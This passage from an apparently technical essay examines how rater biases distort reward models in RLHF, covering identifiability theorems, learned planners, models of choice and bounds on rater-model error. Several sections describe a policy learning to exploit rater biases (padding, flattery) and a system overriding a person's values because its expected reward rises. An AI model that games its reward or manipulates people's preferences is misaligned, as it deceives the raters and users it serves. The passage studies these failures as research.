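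Tone and accuracy may also be hard to separate in the trained system. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models on answers rewritten to sound warmer without changing their content. The models' error rate on factual and medical questions rose by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Three models trained on colder versions of the answers mostly did as well as before or better. Ibrahim and colleagues did not train on ratings, so rewarding warmth might have a different effect. But a developer who treats warmth as a legitimate preference would still need to check that rewarding it doesn't introduce errors that no rater wanted.

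Coyne also warns against mixing roles that conflict. A developer who selects raters for agreeing with company policy can't then claim that they represent the public, because that claim would make the developer look less responsible for the results than it is. Outsiders may find it hard to check whether a developer has done this. D'Alonzo and colleagues read OpenAI's public reports and product documents from 2017 onwards and concluded that current disclosure about RLHF is too limited for people with different values to evaluate the resulting systems properly.

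### Many biases at once

Even after a developer has decided what raters are for, the list of possible biases is long. A test collection that Horter and colleagues used covers 30 cognitive biases, which could interact in 435 pairs. Researchers also keep finding new ones. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted despite earlier work on them. They also found that reward models could favour the style of particular language models.

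The size of each bias may also vary with the person, the situation and time. Lindner and El-Assady argue that a realistic model of human feedback has to be personal, contextual and dynamic. An expert can judge situations that a novice can't, and a conscientious person may evaluate a system differently from a careless one. A doctor assessing medical information is likely to be more careful than someone using a phone assistant. People also learn about a system as they use it, which changes how they respond.

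Lindner and El-Assady offer research questions instead of a formula, including whether developers can model personality and context separately or whether each changes the effect of the other. They say existing research doesn't answer these questions because neuroscience so far describes behaviour in too much detail to be useful for this purpose, and psychology is often too broad to show how someone will rate an AI system.

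PluriHarms provides some evidence that personal traits interact. Li and colleagues found that raters' traits, taken one at a time, explained 2.3% of the variation in harm scores. Allowing for combinations of traits raised this to 6.9%. Political differences, for example, mattered more in combination with experience of online abuse. Features of the requests explained about 27%. These results don't show which differences are biases, and Li and colleagues treat much of the disagreement as reflecting people's values.

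### When correcting one bias makes things worse

Suppose answer A is long and cautious, with a true reward of 2.0. Answer B is short and neutral in tone, with a true reward of 1.5. Raters add 1.0 to A for its length and subtract 0.9 for its cautious tone, so A seems worth 2.1. The two biases nearly cancel, so A's apparent lead of 0.6 is close to its true lead of 0.5.

A developer who has read about length bias but not the effect of tone subtracts 1.0 from A. The table shows the result and A's share of the trained policy's answers, assuming the policy starts evenly split and the optimisation strength k is 5.

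| Correction | A's estimated lead | Error in the estimate | A's share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.1 | 95% |
| Length only | −0.4 | 0.9 | 12% |
| Tone only | 1.5 | 1.0 | More than 99% |
| Both | 0.5 | 0 | 92% |

Correcting for length alone reverses the ranking, even though the developer measured the length bias perfectly. When two biases push in opposite directions, removing one brings the estimate closer to the truth only if that bias is more than twice as large as the other. If they push in the same direction, removing either one helps.

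Correcting nothing until the developer understands every bias is also risky, because the biases cancel only for answers that are both long and cautious. A policy in training can learn to write long answers in a neutral tone, which gain the full 1.0 for length and lose nothing for caution. A reward model that is nearly right about the answers in its training data could therefore still encourage padding. To see whether a correction helps, the developer would have to test it on answers that combine these features in different ways, including combinations the original policy rarely produced.

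### Overruling the rater

Correcting for a bias means telling raters, in effect, that they did not want what they chose. Horter and colleagues raise this objection to their own method, which gives less weight to choices that look biased. They acknowledge that a system risks being paternalistic when it decides what is true despite explicit feedback. Coyne sees a similar danger in treating raters as extensions of the developer, because a few designers then decide for everyone.

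Horter and colleagues reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. In the Linda problem, for example, people read about Linda, who is outspoken and cares about social justice. Most judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Most raters would probably accept the correction once they saw the reason. The reply is weaker for a preference such as warmth over bluntness, which breaks no rule of logic.

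Leaving ratings uncorrected is also a choice, because a developer who fits the standard model assumes that b is the same for every answer. That assumption is wrong whenever raters have a known bias towards some answers. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) argues that aligning AI systems with observed preferences can unintentionally introduce biases. Building a rater's mistake into answers for millions of users is different from respecting that person's mistaken choice about their own life. A mistaken correction would also reach those users, so the developer needs good evidence of an error before correcting for it.

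The strength of the objection depends on the rater's role. It has little force against a developer who hired raters to apply company policy. A developer who treats raters as evidence about a fact can overrule them when better evidence, such as a medical reference, contradicts their choice, but overruling raters who were consulted as authorities defeats the purpose of asking them.

A developer can often avoid overruling raters by asking them again. If a rater approved an answer with a hidden error, the developer can point out the error and ask for a new rating. If a rater may have responded to tone, the developer can ask them to compare two versions with the same content. If the rating changes, the rater has made the correction. This takes more work than adjusting a formula, and it may not settle a constructed preference, because the second rating can depend on the wording of the question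 as much as the first did. If a rater gives different answers under two fair wordings and stands by both, the developer still has to choose which wording to train on.

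## Separating biases from values in the data

A developer who suspects that flattery sways raters can't measure and subtract that bias using ordinary ratings, no matter how many they collect.

### Two explanations of the same votes

In the earlier example, raters choose between a careful answer, A, worth 2.0, and a flattering answer, B, and pick B 67% of the time. One developer concludes that B is worth 1.2 and that flattery adds 1.5 to its apparent value. Another concludes that B is worth 2.7, because raters value the encouragement. Both put B's apparent value at 2.7, so they make the same prediction for every future vote.

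| Explanation | B's true reward | Bias term | B's predicted win rate | Better answer | B's share after training at k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery is a bias | 1.2 | 1.5 | 67% | A | 2% |
| Flattery has value | 2.7 | 0 | 67% | B | 97% |

Either mistake lowers the policy's average true reward. If B is worth 1.2, the second developer's policy averages 1.22 instead of a possible 1.99. If B is worth 2.7, the first developer's policy averages 2.01 instead of a possible 2.68.

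Any other split that adds up to 2.7 fits equally well. Requiring the bias to be the same for every flattering answer doesn't help, because the value raters place on flattery could also be the same in every answer.

In 2015, Paul Christiano described an extreme version of this problem, in which a developer has unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations. The developer must use the table to work out roughly what the person wants. Christiano called this the "easy goal inference problem" and considered it wide open. The usual practice of preferring more accurate models leads only to a perfect imitation of the person, mistakes included. To do better than the person, a system needs a model of the mistakes, because that model determines which parts of the behaviour to discard. Christiano thought simple error models could work for narrow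 tasks such as driving between two places, but probably not for designing a city.

### Any values can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem goes well beyond flattery. They describe a person by a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. A rater model is a planner for ratings. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. A planner and reward function fit the person if p(R) equals that behaviour.

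Any reward function is consistent with a person's observed behaviour when paired with a suitable planner, such as one that ignores the reward function and always returns that behaviour. Someone who orders coffee every morning might want coffee, tea or something unrelated to drinks, if their planner turns every wish into an order for coffee. Further observation can't rule any of these out, because they would all remain possible even if the observer knew everything the person would do.

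Hedging can't fully protect a system either. Suppose it must choose between two answers, each of which could be worth anything from −1 to 1. Either choice could leave it 2 points worse off than the other. Tossing a coin limits the average loss to 1 point, and no other rule guarantees a smaller one. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, in general, a system without further assumptions can never rule out losing at least half as much as the worst possible policy would.

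Many of the planners that fit are absurd, so a developer might hope to exclude them by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs that are both simple and useless:

- The person values nothing, and the planner produces the observed behaviour regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do and 0 for anything else, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. On this view nobody ever makes a mistake.
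- The person gets a reward of −1 for whatever they in fact do and 0 for anything else, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest reward. On this view everybody always does what they least want.

A standard reward model comes close to the no-mistakes view, because it counts whatever systematically wins votes as something raters value.

### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. The shortest program that produces the simplest pair of planner and reward function fitting a person's behaviour can also produce the behaviour itself, with one more short instruction that applies the planner to the reward function. A few more instructions turn the behaviour into any of the three useless pairs, so all three are almost as simple as the simplest pair.

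Choosing the simplest explanation also can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. If the planner p and reward function R fit the data, so do −R and a planner that reverses the sign of its input before applying p. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the program's length. For example, a rater with β = −1, who tends to pick the worse answer, would still choose B 67% of the time if A were worth −2.0 and B −2.7.

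This argument depends on the programming language. The length of the shortest program for a given pair differs between two languages by no more than a fixed amount, but that amount can be enormous. Someone could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the correct pair and every other pair takes a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which the conversions they use, such as reversing both signs, add at most a small number of bits, c. Ordinary languages seem to qualify, since finding the action with the highest reward takes only a short loop. But they rely on intuition for how small c should be, and acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

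They also conjecture that the pair most people would accept is considerably more complex than the useless ones. It would have to record the exact strength of every bias and account for why an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is weaker, because the behaviour already contains the effects of these biases. The shortest program that produces it might therefore work by combining the person's real values with their real biases. The correct pair would then be as simple as any other, but its mirror image would be about equally simple, so a developer would still need some other reason to choose between them.

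Armstrong and Mindermann call such reasons normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what people value, or about what counts as rational, that can't be inferred from observation alone. People constantly judge one another's mistakes and often agree, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions. In the example, a developer could add the assumption that flattery has no value.

### Defining manipulation

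An appendix to the same paper defines manipulation in terms of planners and rewards. A system might, for example, show people manipulative advertisements and infer from their purchases that they like the product. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a system overrides a person's reward function, R, when it puts the person in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret. Regret is the difference between the most R the person could have obtained and the R they did obtain.

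If B is worth 1.2, raters who choose it lose 0.8 points. Flattery raises their chance of choosing B from 31% to 67%, which raises their average regret from 0.25 to 0.53. If B is worth 2.7, choosing it causes no regret. The developer therefore has to decide what raters value before using the definition to determine whether flattery is manipulative.

Behaviour after an override also has several explanations. If a system has pushed a person into wanting something new, the person may be acting rationally on new values, or may have kept the old values but lost the ability to act on them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system may gain from an override even if it assigns the first explanation a low probability. Suppose it assigns a 99% probability to the person's original values, under which the best outcome is worth 10. Making the person want something easy to supply would be worth 1,000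 under the new values and 5 under the original ones. The expected reward from the override is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 5 = 14.95, which is more than 10.

The definition has no natural baseline, because failing to make an irrational person more rational also counts as an override. By this standard, a system that took control of someone's choices for their own good could count as reducing manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formulas don't capture self-determination.

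### An attempt to learn the planner

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a few weak assumptions would be enough to learn a planner, since the theorem rules out learning one with no assumptions. Their motivating example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. People commonly underestimate how long work will take, so the student probably wanted to finish on time. A model that allows only random errors can't distinguish this student from one who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias could be worse. An AI system that assumes people give too much weight to immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing and delete the draft so that the student could write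 it again.

Shah and colleagues simulated people moving around small maps, 14 squares by 14, in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties and moves sometimes slipped sideways. One simulated person was optimal and five had biases:

- Two gave too much weight to immediate rewards. One of them did not foresee giving in to a nearby small reward, while the other foresaw it and took a longer, riskier route to avoid the temptation.
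- An overconfident person underestimated the chance of slipping, and an underconfident one overestimated it.
- A short-sighted person planned only a few steps ahead.

Each of the six also had a version that made random errors.

The researchers trained a neural network to act as the planner. Given a map and a set of rewards, it predicted how the person would move. They could hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards until its predictions matched the person's behaviour. They assumed throughout that a person plans the same way on similar maps. That assumption alone would still allow the mirror-image explanation, so they added one of two others. In one version, they knew the rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 maps, used those to train the planner, and inferred the rewards for the rest. In the other, they knew no rewards but assumed that people were close to optimal. They first trained the planner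 to imitate a simulated optimal person, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

They scored each method by planning with the rewards it inferred and measuring what fraction of the maximum true reward the plan earned. The table averages their results for people with and without random errors.

| Method | Without random errors | With random errors | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural planner that assumes an optimal person | 87% | 47% | 67% |
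| Neural planner that assumes a Boltzmann-rational person | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Neural planner learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Neural planner learned from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planner that assumes an optimal person | 96% | 48% | 72% |

When all the planners were neural networks, learning the planner worked better on average than assuming a fixed one. But a neural planner only approximates good planning. For people without random errors, replacing an exact planner with a neural one lowered performance by about nine points, and learning the biases recovered none of that loss. Shah and colleagues therefore concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

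That conclusion is less convincing for people who make random errors. The exact planner did badly with most of them, earning only 9% for the person who was otherwise optimal. The researchers had built it to match someone optimal, so it probably failed more because that assumption was wrong than because exact planning is weak.

Their results also show that a model can predict moves well while inferring the wrong values. When they left out the near-optimal start and trained the planner and the rewards together, the network predicted 72% of an optimal person's moves on new maps, more than any other method, but planning with its inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum. The exact planner predicted only 26% of the moves, partly because several moves are often equally good, but planning with its inferred rewards earned 98%.

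Shah and colleagues recommended a compromise between learning everything from data and building in known biases. They tested only simulated people on simple maps, where they could check the inferred rewards against the true ones.

### Better models of error

Some later work follows that advice by modeling more realistic kinds of error. Laidlaw and Dragan, who gave the earlier example of a person walking the same long route to work every day, proposed a model that can represent such habits. In their Boltzmann policy distribution, a person settles on a whole way of behaving, π, rather than making a fresh random choice at each step. The probability of settling on π is proportional to exp(β × J(π)), where J(π) is the average total reward π earns. Each action then provides evidence about which way of behaving the person has settled on.

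Suppose routes A, B and C are worth 1, 2 and 1, and β = 1. Before any walks are observed, the model gives B a probability of 58% and the others 21% each. Suppose also that a person who has settled on a route takes it 90% of the time. After four walks along A, A is almost certainly their habit, and the model gives it a probability of about 90% for the fifth day. The ordinary Boltzmann model still gives B a probability of 58%.

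Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. By adapting to each player during a session of less than three minutes, the model predicted their moves nearly as well as one trained on recordings of other people playing. It could do this because the goal of the game was known. Without a known goal, four walks along route A could equally well mean that the person likes the view. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve reward inference too, but left this to future work.

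Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) also treat the reward as known in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*. They modelled drivers who notice only some of the objects on the road, and tried to infer which objects each of 1,000 simulated drivers tended to overlook from 125 of that driver's trips. Their estimates were more accurate for a tendency to ignore traffic cones, which carried a small penalty if hit, than for a tendency to ignore parked cars, where a collision ended the trip. In their model, drivers pay attention to whatever matters most for reaching the goal, even if they are biased against noticing it, which makes that bias harder to detect. A developer who relied on such estimates could miss some of the most consequential biases.

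### Large learned models of choice

Researchers can now also predict human choices with models that build in no theory of error. Oh and Gobet (2026) recount in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* that in 2021 a neural network trained on about 13,000 choices between gambles captured patterns that all 21 existing theories had missed. Centaur, which *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* introduced in 2025, covers far more kinds of decision. Its developers fine-tuned a language model with 70 billion parameters on 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than models designed for particular tasks.

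Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models smaller than Centaur on the same data and found that 0.6 billion parameters could be enough to match it on familiar experiments. On eighteen new experiments, larger models did better, and the gap between the best and worst of their eight main models was almost nine times as wide as on familiar ones. Removing the content of the questions and feedback eliminated about three quarters of what the models had learned, so they were not just continuing patterns in a person's earlier choices.

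A model that predicts people's choices well may still simulate people poorly. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had Centaur play a game in which one option paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds switched halfway through. People usually change their choice within several turns of the switch. Centaur predicted individual choices well, but when it played by itself it adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never changed its choice. The type of language model may also matter. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), which used a dataset 3.5 times the size of Centaur's, found that training language models to be assistants consistently makes them worse at matching human behaviour. Developers should therefore be cautious about using chatbots as stand-ins for raters.

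These models can still help find biases to investigate. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports that in a task close to Centaur's training experiments, the model's simulated choices led to theories that also held for people. It recommends turning to human participants for tasks further from those experiments.

None of this separates bias from value. According to Oh and Gobet, their models don't explain how a person arrives at a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem assumes perfect prediction, so even a successor to Centaur that predicted perfectly could not get around it. Such a model would predict the 67% vote for B but would not show whether B is worth 1.2 or 2.7.

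### Removing the flattery

A developer can learn more by changing the conditions under which people rate. The simplest experiment is to remove the flattery from B without changing its content. If B's win rate against A drops from 67% to 31%, the flattery had added 1.5 points to B's apparent value.

Calling those 1.5 points a bias assumes that flattery has no value to the rater. That seems reasonable for someone checking a tax calculation, but less so for someone sharing a first poem, who may want encouragement as well as criticism. Attributing the points to flattery also assumes that the edit changed nothing else. Cutting the praise may make an answer shorter or colder, and raters may respond to that.

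Some biases don't show up even when an experimenter intervenes. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study users who choose repeatedly between options that succeed or fail at unknown rates. An observer sees the choices but not the outcomes. Suppose a user notices only half of all successes. This user treats an option that succeeds 80% of the time as an unbiased user would treat one that succeeds 40% of the time. If every option succeeds twice as often for the biased user as for the unbiased one, the observer can only guess which user is biased.

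Biechy and colleagues then let the observer make an option fail. An unbiased user soon gives up on it. A user with confirmation bias, who overlooks failures that contradict a high opinion of the option, keeps choosing it. In simulations, forcing failures separated the two kinds of user with 90% reliability within 16 to 27 rounds. But it can't identify the user who misses half of all successes, because that user responds to forced failures just as an unbiased one does. A developer therefore needs some idea of how the bias works before designing a useful intervention.

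The researchers did not test people, and they warn that 16 failures in a row would frustrate real users or drive them away. They also say developers should never fabricate outcomes. Removing flattery from an answer is a milder intervention because the rater still judges a real answer.

### Tasks with known answers

People's choices reveal more about their errors when a developer knows their goals. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices alone can't identify both what people want and what they believe, but treating the reward as known makes the beliefs easier to identify. In its example, a serving player gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing.

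A developer could show raters pairs of equally accurate answers, only one of which contains flattery, and ask which is more accurate. If raters choose the flattering answer 82% of the time, the bias term is ln(0.82/0.18), or about 1.5. The developer doesn't need to assume that flattery has no value in general, because the question was only about accuracy.

To use this estimate on tasks without known answers, the developer must assume that the bias is the same size there. Shah and colleagues made a similar assumption, that people plan in the same way on similar maps, and called it strong. The developer's assumption is doubtful for flattery because, as the survey findings on wording suggest, opinions may be easier to sway than factual answers. A bias measured on factual questions could therefore underestimate the bias on opinions.

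### Repeated items

Showing each rater the same pair several times can reveal whether the 67% comes from raters who choose inconsistently or from consistent raters who disagree with each other.

A developer who draws conclusions from repeated items has to assume that the rater's values haven't changed between showings and that the rater isn't just remembering the earlier choice. Repeated items also don't show whether a consistent choice is right. A rater who picks the same response every time may have a lasting weakness for flattery or may value encouragement. Laidlaw and Dragan could call a repeated choice an error only because they knew the goal of the game, so repeated items are most useful in tasks with known answers.

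### Response times and other signs of how people decide

Raters usually decide faster when one option seems clearly better, so quick votes for B suggest a large gap in apparent value. They don't show how much of that gap is bias unless bias and value affect the choice at different speeds. Suppose the developer gives some raters ten seconds and others five minutes, and B wins 75% of the hurried votes but 45% of the unhurried ones. B's flattery may make an immediate impression, while its mistakes take time to find.

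Treating the difference between fast and slow judgements as bias assumes that the slow ones are closer to what raters value. That is plausible when raters use the extra time to check facts, but less so for tone, where a rater with five minutes may talk themselves out of a response they really like. The developer should assign time limits at random, because if raters choose their own pace, the slow judgements may come from harder pairs or more careful raters.

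Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker hand to show how seeing more of the way a decision is made could reveal the goal behind it. Alice calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that Bob will probably lose. Or she may want to please Bob by losing, and judge from his confident play that he will probably win. These opposite goals lead to the same call. An observer who could see whether Alice relied on the cards or on Bob's manner could tell which goal she had. This assumes the observer has correctly identified what each part of Alice's thinking represents, which is much harder to do for a brain than for a labelled computer program.

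### Reflection

Asking raters to choose again after explaining B's flattery and errors to them assumes that their judgements after reflection express their values better than their first reactions do. It also assumes that the explanation informs them without pushing them towards the developer's own view.

Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons to doubt the second part. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. Other research found that the order of questions affects how people assess their own values.

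The developer can test for this by giving one group of raters the best case against flattery and another the best case for it. If both groups then prefer A, the result probably doesn't depend on which argument they heard. If each group adopts the view it was given, the developer has measured the effect of the arguments and still doesn't know how valuable B is.

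## How accurate a rater model needs to be

Every way of separating bias from value depends on an assumption that may be slightly wrong, so a developer will never have a perfect rater model. Several studies suggest that a roughly accurate model is good enough. But most of them concern people who demonstrate a task rather than compare answers, and they mostly measure the average error in the learned reward. Training moves a policy towards the answers that the reward model overrates most, and the average error can be small even when the error on those answers is large.

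### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a slightly wrong model of a person leads to only a slightly wrong inferred reward. They measured the model's error as the KL divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the predicted ones, and the reward's error as the squared distance between its inferred and true parameters.

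In their first result, Hong and colleagues proved that a person could differ from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount in every situation and still lead the developer to infer a badly wrong reward. This holds for any task with a continuous range of actions and any record of someone's choices. In their example, someone picks a number from 0 to 1, and a hidden parameter determines whether low or high numbers are better. This person is Boltzmann-rational, except that when low numbers are better, they hugely overvalue a tiny interval next to 1. The interval is so narrow that they rarely pick from it. But if the only recorded choice is 1, the developer wrongly concludes that high numbers are better.

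Hong and colleagues doubt that this happens in practice, because the bias would have to fall exactly on the choices the developer happened to record and not affect nearly identical ones.

They then identified a condition, called log-concavity, that excludes such cases. It means roughly that as a reward parameter rises, a choice that has started to become less likely cannot become more likely again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Most simple models of choice meet this condition, but some do not. In one small maze, moving up is the best first step when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so a sensible person's chance of moving up falls and then rises again as the parameter increases.

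The proof needs a strong form of the condition, in which the logarithm of each choice probability curves downwards by at least some amount c everywhere. Then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The true reward's loss on the choices exceeds the best-fitting reward's by at most the average KL divergence. The loss rises by at least c/2 times the squared distance from the best fit, so the true reward can't be far from the fitted one.

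The bound also holds in the example of the careful answer, A, and the flattering answer, B. B is truly worse by 0.8 points, but flattery adds 1.5, so raters pick B 67% of the time and the fitted reward puts B ahead by 0.7. A rater model that left out the bias would predict 31%. The KL divergence between those two predictions is 0.27, and c is about 0.21 over this range, so the squared error can be at most 2.5, and it is actually 1.5², or 2.25. If flattery added only 0.15 points, the divergence would be about a hundredth as large and the error in the reward a tenth as large. So for a single pair of answers, a more accurate rater model gives a more accurate reward.

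Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments. They simulated people in small mazes who underestimated their chance of slipping or cared too little about later rewards. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the assumed model of the person. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate them, then gradually changed the assumed model from a near-perfect player to one closer to the imitation. As the model became more accurate, so did the inferred position of the landing pad.

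In each of these experiments, the developer had to infer only one number, such as the value of a goal or the position of the pad. A reward model for a chatbot has to score a huge variety of answers, and it is unlikely to meet the strong condition, which requires every recorded choice to carry information about every parameter. A comparison between two poems, for example, may carry no information about how to score a medical answer. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on the bound where its conditions fail could lead to catastrophically bad inferences without anyone noticing.

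### Biased people can reveal more

A known bias can even improve reward inference. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, and inferred each person's reward using the correct model of that person. In 20 small random environments, seven of the eight kinds could make the inference more accurate than it was for a perfectly rational person, given enough data and the right degree of irrationality.

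A rational person may do the same thing no matter what they want. In a driving simulation, Chan and colleagues gave the driver one of four possible rewards, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars in every case, so the observer learned almost nothing about the driver's preference. A driver who planned only three or five steps ahead also merged if speed mattered little, but mistakenly left the road to overtake if it mattered a lot, so the observer could infer how much the driver cared about speed.

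Biased raters can give a more precise measurement than unbiased ones if the developer knows the bias. Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 5 points. Unbiased raters at β = 1 choose A 99.3% of the time, and it takes a great many votes to tell this from the 99.8% expected for a 6-point gap. If the raters also have a bias worth 4.5 points in B's favour, they choose A 62% of the time. The number of votes needed to measure a gap to a given precision is proportional to 1/(p × (1 − p)), where p is the win rate, so the biased raters need only about a thirty-fifth as many votes. But if the developer's estimate of the bias is wrong by 1 point, the measured gap is wrong by 1 point too, and more votes do not help.

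Chan and colleagues found that treating biased people as Boltzmann-rational sometimes made the inferred rewards less accurate than the initial guesses, made before observing any behavior. In one maze, a short-sighted person walked to a small nearby reward because they didn't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. Under a Boltzmann model, this choice is evidence that the two rewards are about equally valuable.

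The model did not have to be exact. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength, or a different form of short-sightedness from the real one, still gave much better results than assuming Boltzmann rationality. However, all of these people were simulated. Chan and colleagues also say that benefiting from irrationality, rather than just limiting the damage, still requires a precise model.

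A simpler approach is to keep the Boltzmann model and choose β more carefully. Ghosal and colleagues gave simulated people a known reward to pursue, observed how well they did, and estimated β from the result before inferring an unknown reward. The fitted β worked better than the default of 1 for people who were short-sighted or who cared only about the most intense moment of an experience. It made no difference for people who were too optimistic or pessimistic, because their best-fitting β varied from one reward to another, so a value measured on one task did not carry over to the next. Even where fitting β helped, knowing the true bias often helped much more.

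Ghosal and colleagues also found that setting β too low is safer than setting it too high. If one answer is truly worse than another by one point, a rater has a 27% chance of choosing it at β = 1 but less than a 1% chance at β = 5. A developer who assumes the higher value will treat one mistake as strong evidence against the true reward. In a study with seven people, fitting β improved the results from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult by using controls that tended to slip. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Those comparisons were between paths through a maze, so flattery could not affect the rater's choices.

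### Which errors are harmless

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) proved two results about exactly which mistakes are harmless when a developer has unlimited data and assumes Boltzmann rationality.

- The learned reward leads to the right best policy exactly when the real person, in every situation, chooses the truly best option more often than any other. The person's errors can otherwise take any form, as long as every option has some chance of being chosen.
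- The learned reward ranks all policies correctly only if the person really is Boltzmann-rational and the developer has at most the wrong β.

The first result allows for considerable error in the rater model. If flattery added only 0.5 points to B, raters would still choose A more often, so a developer who ignored the bias would correctly identify A as the better answer. But its condition has to hold for every available answer. A slightly worse version of A with a little added flattery can win more votes than A, and a language model can make such a change to almost any answer.

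The second result matters because developers rarely train a policy until it maximizes the score. The penalty for drifting from the starting policy keeps the trained policy giving a mixture of answers, and that mixture depends on every answer's score, not just on which answer scores highest.

These results treat a reward as either right or wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied how wrong it can be, using a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0 only when two rewards rank all policies the same way. They proved that for the Boltzmann model, and for any other model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, an arbitrarily small error in predicted behaviour can lead to an inferred reward at a distance of almost 1 from the true one.

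Two nearly equal answers show how this can happen. If A is better than B by 0.01 points, raters choose it 50.25% of the time at β = 1. A bias that moves the vote half a percentage point toward B reverses the order. That may not matter much, since choosing B by mistake loses only 0.01 points. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their distance is strict and that other measures might allow weaker guarantees.

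Skalse and Abate also disagree with Hong and colleagues about what counts as a small error. Two rewards can be very close by squared distance and still rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate complain, too, that earlier work left the log-concavity condition mostly unexamined. The dispute matters most for tasks that take many steps. Hong and colleagues studied people who give too little weight to later rewards, and derived a bound showing that a small mistake about that weight causes only a small mistake in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate proved that any mistake about the weight, however small, can make the inferred reward wrong by at least half the length of their scale.

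Both results are correct under their own assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that the choices identify a single reward, while Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, if the true reward is still among them. Because large neural reward models are so flexible, Skalse and Abate's less optimistic assumption seems closer to practice.

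### Average error and exploitable error

Even a bound on the average error would not show that a reward is safe to optimise. Suppose 99% of the starting policy's answers resemble A, which the reward model scores correctly at 2.0. The other 1% resemble B, which is worth 1.2 but scores 2.7. The reward model then overrates answers by only 0.015 points on average. The table shows the effect of increasing the optimisation strength k.

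| Training | B's share | Average overrating | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.015 | 1.99 |
| k = 1 | 2% | 0.03 | 1.98 |
| k = 5 | 25% | 0.38 | 1.80 |
| k = 10 | 92% | 1.38 | 1.27 |

The reward model is the same in every row, but training changes which answers the policy produces, which raises the average error about ninetyfold. If the reward model had instead overrated every answer by 0.015 points, the average error would have started at the same value, but training would have done no harm. The harm depends on how much the error varies between answers and whether the policy can learn to produce the answers with the largest error.

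Hong and colleagues recognise a version of this problem. They explain that a developer usually wants to use a learned reward in new settings, and that in some settings small disagreements between the learned and true rewards cause large differences in performance. They could not prove a bound on performance without knowing the setting in advance, so they measured the distance between the learned and true rewards instead.

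Their reason for optimism is also weaker for a system in training. They consider their worst case unlikely because it requires an adversary to place the bias exactly where it does the most damage. But a policy can move towards answers that trigger raters' existing biases, even though it can't choose those biases. If the developer then collects new ratings on those answers, biased comparisons make up a larger share of the data.

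The formula for the trained policy gives a rough idea of how accurate a model of the bias has to be. Suppose a developer subtracts an estimate of the bias that is e points too low. Training then multiplies the odds of a biased answer by an extra exp(k × e). To keep that factor below 2, e must be less than 0.69 at k = 1, 0.14 at k = 5 and 0.07 at k = 10, so harder training requires a more accurate rater model.

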